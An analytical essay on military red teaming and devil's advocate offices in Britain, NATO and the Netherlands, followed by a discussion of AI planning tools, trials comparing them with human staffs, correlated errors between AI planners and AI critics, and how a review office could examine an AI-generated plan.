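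### Setting up a team

For those who still want a formal team, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends four to eight members, ideally six. Smaller teams lack variety, and people contribute less in larger ones. Some members should be experts on the subject and others good analysts who know nothing about it. Shryock and the founders of the CIA's Red Cell would have wanted the same mixture.

Every team needs a sponsor, who sets the question, defines the scope and gives the team its authority. The sponsor should be ready to act on the findings and should persuade the rest of the organisation to tolerate criticism. The team reports to the sponsor in writing, in a briefing or both, and the planners will probably see the findings as well. The team's criticism should be fair and impersonal without avoiding hard truths.

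This arrangement makes the team independent of the planners but dependent on the sponsor. The ministry recognises part of the danger, warning that an unscrupulous sponsor can use a red team for "hatchet jobs" on other people's work. A sponsor can also protect a favourite plan by asking a narrow question, such as whether the supply arrangements will work rather than whether the operation makes sense. Beyond a general wish for a "psychologically safe space", the ministry offers no protection for members' careers, and it does not ask sponsors to answer the findings in writing.

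A temporary team also disbands when its project ends, so it cannot keep checking an open question for three years, as Kashi did in Israel with Hezbollah's missiles.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many people follow this advice. The ministry wrote in 2021 that red teaming had become more widely used in Britain over the previous ten years, but gave no figures. People are circulating the handbook, though not necessarily using it. The UK Resilience Academy, which trains people to prepare for emergencies, recommends it to other organisations, and the Covid-19 Inquiry has published a copy as an exhibit.

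### NATO's facilitators

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO based its red teaming programme largely on the 2013 British guide. NATO calls the practice "alternative analysis" and applies it to decisions and plans as well as intelligence. The alliance published the second edition of its handbook in 2017, four years before Britain turned away from formal teams.

NATO relies on trained facilitators rather than a separate office of critics. A facilitator leads a headquarters staff through techniques such as listing assumptions or imagining failure, and the staff members supply the criticism. Suppose a staff is planning to evacuate civilians by sea. The facilitator asks everyone to write down, alone, what the plan takes for granted. A junior logistics officer writes that the port's only heavy crane must be working, and that it broke down last month. The officer already knew this but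 had not thought it was their place to interrupt.

This approach is good at bringing out the clues scattered among participants in a hidden profile. The facilitator needs no special access because the participants already have it, and planners are less likely to resent faults they found themselves. The approach probably also suits an alliance, where an office that issued its own verdict on a plan might seem to side with one member against another.

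The facilitator has no opinion to defend, however. If everyone in the room shares a false belief, a well-run session may only make them more confident in it. A commander who doesn't want criticism can decline to hold a session, and there will be no separate dissenting paper to embarrass anyone later. NATO could learn something by counting how many sessions led a staff to change its plan, especially if someone other than the facilitator did the counting.

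### The defence secretary's office of challenge

While the ministry was playing down formal teams in its handbook, it was building a permanent office that runs them. It had set up an experimental net assessment unit in 2018. In December 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, added a "challenge" function, according to *Dr Rob Johnson appointed Director of SONAC*, a notice from CCW, an Oxford research centre. SONAC stands for the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge. Unlike the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, it was meant to test current plans as well as compare rival powers' strengths.

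Policy Exchange's *The MoD's newly independent 'net assessment' capability can make a huge difference* welcomed an office of 15 people. By October 2022 SONAC had filled about half of its 25 posts. Johnson, a historian and former soldier, had become director that May on a two-year secondment.

Johnson told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that SONAC worked directly for the defence secretary's office, so other parts of the ministry could not interfere. He sent the minister a weekly report on matters the minister might not hear about from others. SONAC also had what he called a "hotline" to the minister. When someone obstructed an early inquiry, Wallace authorised the team to investigate freely. Johnson said people then cooperated without his having to invoke that authority.

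When another team was planning a new military capability, SONAC's involvement went roughly like this:

1. SONAC joined at the design stage, before the team had committed itself.
2. It asked questions, such as what the Chinese were doing, why the work was taking so long, and what the ministry would have to give up to pay for it.
3. The team answered, and the two sides might repeat the exchange several times.
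4. SONAC gave its observations, and sometimes recommendations, and then withdrew.

Johnson said SONAC did not let teams use its work as a rubber stamp. Early involvement makes that harder to prevent, because a team that has answered several rounds of questions can fairly claim that SONAC helped shape the result. But a critic who arrives after the ministry has signed contracts will change very little.

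SONAC also ran wargames, commissioned studies, including one on nations' will to fight, and sought out new experts every week. Johnson, for example, invited academics at Brunel University to answer set questions, including whether the armed forces could protect Britain from air strikes. The Brunel Centre for Intelligence and Security Studies' *Brunel BCISS SONAC Roundtable* contains their answers. Modern Civil Service reported in 2023 that staff anywhere in defence could write "challenge papers" for SONAC. These resemble the "different opinion" memo in Israeli military intelligence, except that they go to an office that welcomes them.

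According to the same 2023 account, which has the best available figure for British red teaming, SONAC had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years, slightly more than one a month. It had also run dozens of informal ones, including quick exercises on Ukraine. The account gives no figure for how many of these exercises changed a decision.

Johnson gave the clearest example of influence. He told the peers that SONAC and its directorate for examining operational capability had studied the state of the British Army and reached some harsh conclusions. The Army had accepted them and was working on an action plan. Most critics in this history achieved less than that, but Johnson had been in the job for only five months and could not yet know whether the Army would carry out the plan.

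### What reporting to a minister gains and risks

SONAC has an advantage over the Israeli review department because it sits in the ministry and answers to the same minister as the generals. A general cannot block its papers or its access, and if a service refuses to hand over a document, the minister can order it to.

The peers worried about SONAC's independence. Lord Alton suggested that ministers could tell SONAC to study only those crises that Britain's existing forces could handle, and then use the results to justify a small budget. Johnson replied that this did not happen, but conceded that independence inside a ministry sounded like "a bit of an oxymoron". He relied on outside experts to keep the work honest. They help, but SONAC chooses them and writes their questions. Ridge warned that the ministry might think it had solved the problem by creating an office with "challenge" in its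 title.

The public has trouble judging an office that serves a minister, because the office owes its frankness to the minister. In October 2022 Johnson told peers that the government's 2021 review of foreign and defence policy had assessed the threats accurately and that its policies had broadly proved correct. He was much more critical in the Defence Committee's *The UK contribution to European Security* (2025), a year after he had left the office. Pressed on what Britain could send to fight immediately, he listed two destroyers, three or four anti-submarine ships and about 30 fighter aircraft. He compared the country's weakness to that of the 1790s.

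The two statements are compatible, since a government can identify threats correctly and still have too few ships to meet them. Johnson may also have been blunter in private. He told the peers that he would soon give the minister and the service chiefs a "pretty robust exposition" of what was wrong. But by the time Parliament heard the bleak version, no one could use it to judge whether SONAC was doing its job.

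At the 2025 hearing the Labour MP Fred Thomas asked Johnson whether the defence secretary had just not been listening. "Did I fail? That is what you are asking," Johnson said. It was not for want of trying, he added, and the real difficulty lay between the defence secretary, the Treasury and the prime minister's office, which decide how much money defence gets. This explanation clears both SONAC and the minister it served of blame, but it is plausible, because a defence secretary who accepts every criticism still cannot buy the missing ships without the Treasury's consent.

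In Johnson's second example, the Ministry of Defence ran a wargame of an armed attack on Britain and invited the other government agencies. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, was unenthusiastic because it regarded the subject as its own. It eventually told the ministry that it would have a plan by November 2024. SONAC's direct access to one minister helps less when the problem belongs to another department. Such access would also have helped less in 2003, because a defence secretary who doubted the case for war would still have had to convince the prime minister.

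By the summer of 2025, SONAC had about 30 staff and had served three ministers from two parties. *Public Appointments* (2025), a written answer to Parliament from the Ministry of Defence, said that summer that the ministry had no plans to abolish it. SONAC has survived changes of minister better than many such offices, but its leadership changed. Malcolm Chalmers, from the defence think tank RUSI, became the defence secretary's strategic adviser and head of review and challenge in August 2025. He sets SONAC's tasks but does not manage its staff, and a civil servant runs it from day to day.

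The split could weaken SONAC. A professor on secondment can anger people and then return to Oxford, but a career official may need their recommendation to get the next post. Chalmers has the outsider's freedom, but his job is not only to challenge the Defence Board, the ministry's top committee. He is also to work closely with the officials who write strategy, to make the department's activities more coherent and to help with strategic communications. The other duties will reduce his independence by making it harder for him to attack a strategy, but they give him access to the discussions where strategy is made.

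The wider reorganisation of defence makes that exchange more important. In April 2025 the ministry divided itself into four areas, one of them a Military Strategic Headquarters, and the chief of the defence staff gained formal command of the heads of the Navy, Army and Air Force for the first time (National Audit Office, *Defence Reform*, 2025). Clearer command should reduce quarrels between the services, but those quarrels sometimes exposed weak assumptions, because each service had an interest in finding fault with the others' plans. The new headquarters therefore has a greater need for a critic. Further changes in April 2026 strengthened ministers' oversight of outside bodies (*MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms*, 2026), but SONAC is already inside the ministry.

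Lester (2026), in *Give Process a Chance*, calls SONAC "a useful attempt" that could not by itself fix the ministry's deeper faults, such as scattered authority and a habit of starting from the budget. Lester, a retired air vice-marshal who supports the reforms, adds that the government that created SONAC soon became too weak politically to do much with it. This fits Johnson's account. The National Audit Office is examining whether the reforms are working, and it could usefully request the 40 or so red team reports and ask what the ministry did about each.

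### The Dutch devil's advocate

The Dutch office has turned from a critic into an auditor. The Defence Intelligence and Security Service created the post of devil's advocate in 2008 to make its analysis more rigorous and counter groupthink. The holder has a small team and reports directly to the service's director. Claver, who holds the post, writes that the team had full access to information from the start.

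At first the team reviewed dozens of finished intelligence products a year. It tested their reasoning, sometimes proposed competing explanations, and discussed its reports with the original analysts. The reviews were meant to teach the analysts rather than punish them. Reviewing finished work is gentler than intervening in a draft, and it gives the critic a fixed text to examine. But readers already have the assessment by then, so the review mostly benefits later assessments.

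The office then began to examine the service as a whole. *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)* (Claver and van de Meeberg, 2021) describes a system that came to cover every stage of intelligence work, from collecting information to gathering customers' feedback. The office also began to examine how far the service's products relied on information from foreign allies. This matters a great deal to a small country, because a minister may take agreement between the Dutch and a larger ally as confirmation even if both are relying on a single intercepted message that the ally collected and shared. An analyst working on one country might never notice how often this happens.

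When the service's budget came under pressure in 2012, its leaders also asked the office to design a system that linked money and staff to the intelligence customers needed. The team produced a "quantification matrix" and a way of collecting customers' opinions, which helped the leaders set priorities.

Some departments began to see the devil's advocate as an arm of management and no longer as a colleague reviewing their work. Their concern was reasonable, because if a critic also helps decide which subjects deserve money, an analyst's honest admission that an assessment rests on thin evidence could lead to their section losing a post. Being useful to the director probably helped the office survive, but it gave analysts a reason to be guarded.

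Claver says steady support from senior leaders protected the office during these disputes. The Israeli department also depended on its director's trust, and the Dutch office may be just as vulnerable if a future director loses interest. To win over the analysts, the team presents its findings in person, holds "roadshows", explains its criteria and keeps a written record of its challenges. That record could show whether analysts changed their judgements, evidence that most histories of such offices lack.

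The published accounts of the office come from people inside it. Claver and van de Meeberg put a question mark after "an effective instrument for quality assurance" in their subtitle, but in a later essay Claver is confident that the office has strengthened the service's work. He doesn't name any assessment that the office corrected. The office does dozens of reviews a year, so the service could test his claim fairly easily by choosing at random which products the office reviews.

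By the mid-2010s the office's main difficulty was keeping its access to data systems. Dutch analysts now depend on software that sorts huge amounts of data before anyone reads them, and Claver thinks that reviewing written assessments is not enough to check it. An assessment may be well argued even though a faulty filter has discarded every report that contradicted it. The team has therefore started to examine the data, models and algorithms behind the assessments, and Claver warns that people may trust a machine's output too much. This work requires technical skills that a devil's advocate did not need in 2008, as well as access to the systems, because a critic who sees only the output cannot tell what the software left out.

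## Tests of AI as planner and as critic

The Dutch devil's advocate examines software that sorts material before analysts read it. Other systems now propose targets or plans, and armed forces have begun to compare those proposals with the work of human staffs.

### Where headquarters use AI for planning

In 2024 Goecks and Waytowich introduced COA-GPT, a program that used a language model to draft courses of action within seconds from a commander's text or images, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). The US Pacific and European commands have since tried Thunderforge, a Pentagon project in which staff plan with the help of AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own. Scale AI, which supplies the software, advertises a 36% cut in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. That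 figure seems to come from mission analysis, an early stage of planning, and it measures speed, not the quality of the plans.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is more widely used but mainly helps staffs find and choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US 18th Airborne Corps needed only twenty people with Maven to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other American systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). NATO also has a Task Force Maven (Forces News, *Melting the frozen middle*). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer American tool meant to offer commanders new targets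 almost at once, but notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such software.

Choosing a target depends on a few claims, such as what a building contains, while planning an operation can depend on dozens. But when one system replaces several, the planners and anyone who reviews their work read the same data, so an outdated record can mislead both.

### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has published results from DASH-2 and DASH-3, two trials of planning software. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH-2 the software produced options about 400 times faster than a human staff, but not all of them would have worked. A general described the errors as subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts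 battle management speed accuracy* nevertheless rated the software as accurate as the human teams.

Nellis Air Force Base announced that the best AI tool in DASH-3, held in the autumn of 2025, did far better than the humans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) added details about the participants and conditions.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
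|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a given mix of aircraft and weapons to a set of targets | Solve varied problems, such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship |
| Human comparison | Staff using their usual methods | Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain |
| Human speed | Three options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
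| AI speed | Ten options in about eight seconds | Under a minute |
| Valid options, humans | About the same share as the software | 48% |
| Valid options, AI | 70% for one tool; one adjustment would have raised this above 90% | 97% for the best of six tools |
| Who reported the scores | The Air Force | The Air Force |

The DASH-3 comparison favours the machines in several ways. It compares the best of six tools with typical human performance, and Breaking Defense gives no scores for the other five. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and imposed time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data.

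Both sides received about 20 pages of background beforehand, including orders and tables. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The 97% was therefore partly the result of human work. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the trial, said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Language models have improved since then, so current tools may make fewer errors, or different ones.

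A more basic limitation is that the planners had no reason to doubt the briefing. The graders seem to have judged whether a plan was workable given the briefing. If it had put an enemy missile battery in the wrong place, a tool could have scored 97% and still sent its aircraft over the battery. The trial tested the same skills as a wargame, but not whether the software would question an assumption. Repeatable public tests, such as *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, could include briefings with planted errors.

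The number of plans is another difficulty. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need 100 hours to read the output of a single tool. In practice a staff would look at the few options the software ranked highest, so a reviewer would have to examine the ranking as well as the plans.

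### Whether people notice the errors

The general who announced the DASH-2 results said that humans would have to check AI plans for the foreseeable future. It is uncertain how well they would do this. The best evidence from a military setting is about recognising aircraft, a much simpler task.

Kahn and colleagues showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy's. The cadets could change their answers after receiving advice, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. An earlier experiment had given the same test to members of the public in nine countries, and the researchers selected 702 of them who were 25 or under and had attended university.

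On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively.

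The researchers also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. But their total of 516 trials seems to include those in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, and keeping a correct answer in those trials is not a sign of distrust. Each cadet saw five easier pictures and received AI advice on about 44% of them, which makes 519 trials, almost exactly the researchers' total.

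Distrust of automated systems can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

West Point's training in AI may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets had volunteered and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. The result may also not carry over to planning. Anyone can compare a wing with a drawing of a wing, but an officer has to know about sensors, and think to ask about them, to notice that a plan uses the wrong one for tomorrow's weather. The experiment also could not measure what people overlook when a machine gives no warning, such as an assumption missing from a plan.

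Better software may make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a tool errs in 30% of plans, and officers who expect trouble catch 80% of the errors. Six of every 100 plans then contain an error that nobody notices. If a better tool errs in only 10% of plans, but officers have come to trust it and catch only 40% of the errors, the number of unnoticed errors is the same.

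These numbers are invented. A service could measure its own by planting errors in AI-generated plans and counting how many its officers find. Neither the Air Force's published scores nor the West Point experiment measured this.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Central Command reportedly relied heavily on Maven to speed up its targeting. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

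Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly included Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026). Nobody has publicly established that a language model chose the target or wrote any part of the plan.

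The three causes in the press reports would need different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful human planner with the same record could have made the same mistake, and someone needed to check how old the evidence was. If officers ignored warnings, the failure resembles what happened to V. in Israel, and more accurate software would not have prevented it. If the people who approved the strike relied too much on AI, they had the time and information to find the error but trusted the system. Investigators could begin to tell these causes apart by finding out what the system displayed, how old its images were, who received the warnings and how long anyone spent checking the target.

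### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model might also criticise plans. It has no career to put at risk by objecting to a general's plan, and it is available at any hour. But human devil's advocates lose much of their effect when listeners know they were assigned the role, and a model's dissent might lose effect in the same way.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 350 people, in 120 small groups, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a recommendation from a separate AI model. The researchers had deliberately removed Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences from that model's training data, and in the experiment it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, against 62.5% of the others.

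A critic based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model then joined most of the groups. It argued against the AI's recommendation in some groups and against the majority's first opinion in others, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout. Only the critic that argued against the AI's recommendation throughout made groups significantly more accurate. The effect was small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation, and barely reached statistical significance, so with four versions of the critic it could be due to chance.

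This critic helped mainly with the kinds of defendant in the AI's training data, and no version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong recommendations. A headquarters would most need help with unfamiliar cases and wrong recommendations. The critic had access to the AI's recommendations but not to information about which defendants were missing from the training data. A human review office that sees only finished reports has the same problem. The groups that argued most with the critic were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, so a headquarters should not judge a critic by how satisfied its staff feel.

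A larger experiment with a newer model had a clearer result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden profile task, which divided the facts about three candidates for a university post among the members. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the text chat without knowing the facts about the candidates. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to agree too soon. Of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 15 (32.6%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately.

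The model's role was closer to that of NATO's facilitators than to a review office. The researchers tested the three kinds of help together, so nobody can tell how much the devil's advocacy contributed. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last doubter to join a majority that was already right. The same push towards agreement could do harm when the majority is wrong. In the experiment each member's information pointed to a different candidate, whereas in Israel in 2023 almost everyone began with the same false belief.

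Neither experiment included differences in rank. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added them in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one. Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI made its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the other half, the junior could also privately send the AI objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

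Juniors rated the decision process 4.9 out of 7 when the AI made its own counterarguments, against 3.8 without AI. When the AI passed on the juniors' objections, the rating fell to 2.9 and they felt less safe speaking up. They had expected the AI to give their views more weight, but they saw the seniors disregard those views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether any decision improved. Each version also involved only about a dozen juniors.

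These results suggest that some people give less weight to dissent from a machine, and that a sincere human objection can lose influence when it seems to come from one. They do not show whether people discount a machine's dissent more than that of a human devil's advocate, because no group in these experiments had a human in that role. Researchers could settle the question with Nemeth's method by giving every group the same written objection, but attributing it to an AI in some groups, to an officer assigned to object in others, and to an officer who meant it in the rest.

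A machine's objections may also lose their effect with repetition. In the 2024 experiment, some groups began to ignore the critic after it repeated the same point several times, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Betts expected leaders to treat a permanent human devil's advocate much the same way.

### When the planner and the critic share blind spots

A critic that makes the same mistakes as the planner is of little use, even if everyone heeds it. Suppose an AI planner accepts one false assumption in 20 of every 100 plans, and a second model reviews them all. If the reviewer misses 30% of the errors, 6 plans in 100 contain an unflagged error. If it misses 80% because it shares the planner's blind spots, 16 plans do.

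How much two models' errors overlap depends on how often each of them errs and on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a planner at 20%, a critic at 30% and a correlation of 0.36, the chance that both accept a false claim is 0.06 + 0.066, or 12.6%. The table gives other cases, under the simplifying assumption that the critic never objects to a sound plan.

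| Critic | Planner's errors that the critic misses | Wrong and unflagged, per 100 plans | Chance that an unflagged plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 100% | 20 | 20% |
| Errs 30% of the time, unrelated errors | 30% | 6 | 7% |
| Errs 30%, correlation 0.26 | 54% | 10.8 | 12% |
| Errs 30%, correlation 0.36 | 63% | 12.6 | 14% |
| Errs 15%, correlation 0.36 | 41% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Shares most of the planner's blind spots | 80% | 16 | 17% |

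The last column matters most to a commander. When the critic shares most of the planner's blind spots, its approval only lowers the chance that a plan is wrong from 20% to 17%, but the commander will probably feel much safer.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true-or-false claims and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Pairing models from different families hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The table suggests that choosing a more accurate critic can help more than choosing one from a different company.

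Overlap was higher in other measurements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. A headquarters that buys its AI planner and AI critic from separate suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

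Forecasts of world events are closer to intelligence assessments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging forecasts, three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent people.

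Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, at least one dissenting model was usually right. A review office with several models could therefore learn more by reading the minority answers than by counting votes, although it would have to work out which to believe.

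Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors before anyone knows the truth. A tester gives two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the bridge can carry tanks" and "the bridge cannot carry tanks". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. The test misses consistent mistakes, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself will mostly make mistakes of this kind.

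Human critics also share blind spots. At least five Israeli bodies missed the coming attack from Gaza after relying on similar information, so the low correlations among independent forecasters may not hold among officers who read the same reports. But a human critic who is less accurate than a model can still catch more of an AI planner's errors if the human's errors overlap less with the planner's. By the same formula, a human who accepts 35% of the false assumptions and whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the planner's would leave about 9 plans in 100 wrong and unflagged. The model, which accepts 30% and has a correlation of 0.36, would leave nearly 13. The human figures are invented, and a service would have to measure its own officers against the planner it uses.

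## How a review office could examine an AI-generated plan

No published record appears to describe a standing red team or devil's advocate office that routinely reviews AI-generated plans. The closest example is the Dutch devil's advocate, whose team examines the data and software behind intelligence assessments. A review of AI-generated plans would have to combine methods that offices already use on human work, published proposals, and some steps that nobody has publicly tried.

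### The Israeli chapter on the information age

Clareta Treger, a major in the reserves, wrote a chapter on automated analysis for the Maarachot book about the Israeli review department. It covers big data and machine learning in intelligence rather than AI-generated plans, but the difficulties are similar. A handful of critics could never read everything the analysts read or match their knowledge of each subject. Automation widens both gaps, and many critics also lack the technical skill to question the software. Officers increasingly trust a machine's output because it looks objective.

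Treger cites 2010 measurements from an organisation that collects intelligence. Its staff processed fewer than 1% of the items in their databases and passed fewer than 1% of those to analysts, so analysts received fewer than one item in 10,000. Software can search the rest, which is a good reason to use it, but then no person has read most of the material, and a critic cannot go through the whole file as Ben Ari did for the second intifada.

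Some errors can't be seen in a finished paper. A program trained on the records of people arrested for terrorism may learn that an arrest predicts an attack, although the arrest often comes after the attack. A program that works in routine times may fail in an emergency, and an enemy may have planted false data. Users may also forget that something can exist without appearing in the data.

Treger therefore wants critics to spend less time on nearly finished papers and more on the "production floor", where staff choose the data and design the search. The chapter proposes that critics use software to look for anomalies, study the service's own computer logs, and build a "review network" of trusted people inside other units. It does not report that Aman has done any of this. The Dutch office has tried something similar to studying logs. It scored its service's predictions and found more than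 80% of them correct, but that figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Reading colleagues' logs and messages could also make critics seem to be working for management. The Dutch office has already come to be seen that way, for other reasons.

### What existing rules require

Britain's main rules on military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936. They cover software that develops courses of action. Staff must say when they have used AI to make a document. When AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of information, and an expert should check any output that supports an important or risky decision. The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a headquarters could skip the expert's check without breaking a rule.

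The directive has other gaps. Developers must record where their data came from, but this rule appears in a passage on machine learning data, so it may not cover the maps and reports that a planning tool reads when it is used. The directive also exempts common office assistants when the risk is low, so an officer who drafts a plan with one might wrongly think that no rules apply. The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state". According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the duty to monitor AI's performance has not yet been written into concrete contract terms.

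American policy puts more weight on speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that requires adopting leading AI models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not imposed by law. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor and correct a system's operation and results.

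Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum named no office to do this work and provided no money for it. Their objection is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum told the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. But having written methods does not ensure that anyone applies them. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials admit some projects do not closely follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines.

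The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, notes that it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only drafts a plan. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days.

The British and American rules mostly deal with testing the tool. A tool that passes every test can still draft a bad plan from an outdated map, and none of these rules requires anyone to argue against a particular plan.

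### A review of one invented plan

Suppose a task force must reinforce a partner country's garrison before an attack that intelligence officers expect in about seven days. An AI system reads the mission, maps and reports, then proposes flying 2,000 tonnes of equipment to a nearby airfield in 40 flights by heavy aircraft. The airfield can handle ten flights a day, so everything would arrive within four days.

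| Step in the review | Status |
|---|---|
| Obtain the prompt, the data sources and the discarded options | Maarachot proposes using system logs; asking for these particular items is an inference |
| List the assumptions | Existing practice for human plans; Gerber proposes it for every update of a plan |
| Check the dates and origins of key facts | Existing practice in British red teaming of human work; an inference for AI-generated plans |
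| Rerun with one assumption reversed, then with a different model | Inference |
| Write the counter-case | Existing Israeli practice for intelligence assessments; an inference for AI-generated plans |
| Require a recorded reply | Existing Israeli rule for formal counter-papers; Gerber proposes it for military plans |

The office asks for the exact prompt, the model version, every document the software retrieved and the options it dropped. It finds that an officer had told the software to "prioritise speed", and that the software had dropped a sea route because it would take six days. The office can also request a "data card", which describes the data, and a "system card", which sets out a system's risks and the setting in which it works. A British handbook for AI suppliers recommends both documents, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The cards describe the tool in general,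 so the office still needs the log for this plan.

The plan assumes a runway that can bear loaded heavy aircraft, permission to land, fuel at the airfield and an enemy who waits a week. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for American defence, would have developers attach evidence to each explicit claim about a system. The office can do the same with a plan, writing "the runway can bear loaded heavy aircraft" and attaching whatever supports it. Reviewers can then start with the assumptions that have no supporting evidence.

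The office could check the dates and origins of the plan's sources. The software cites three documents as separate confirmations of the runway's strength, but all three take their figure from one engineering survey. That survey is 14 months old and predates a season of heavy floods.

The office does its reruns on a separate copy of the system, so that its test data cannot leak into real plans. It changes the runway record to "light aircraft only". Light aircraft carry a third as much, so the force would need 120 flights and twelve days, and would arrive too late. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the office runs the original and altered versions ten times each.

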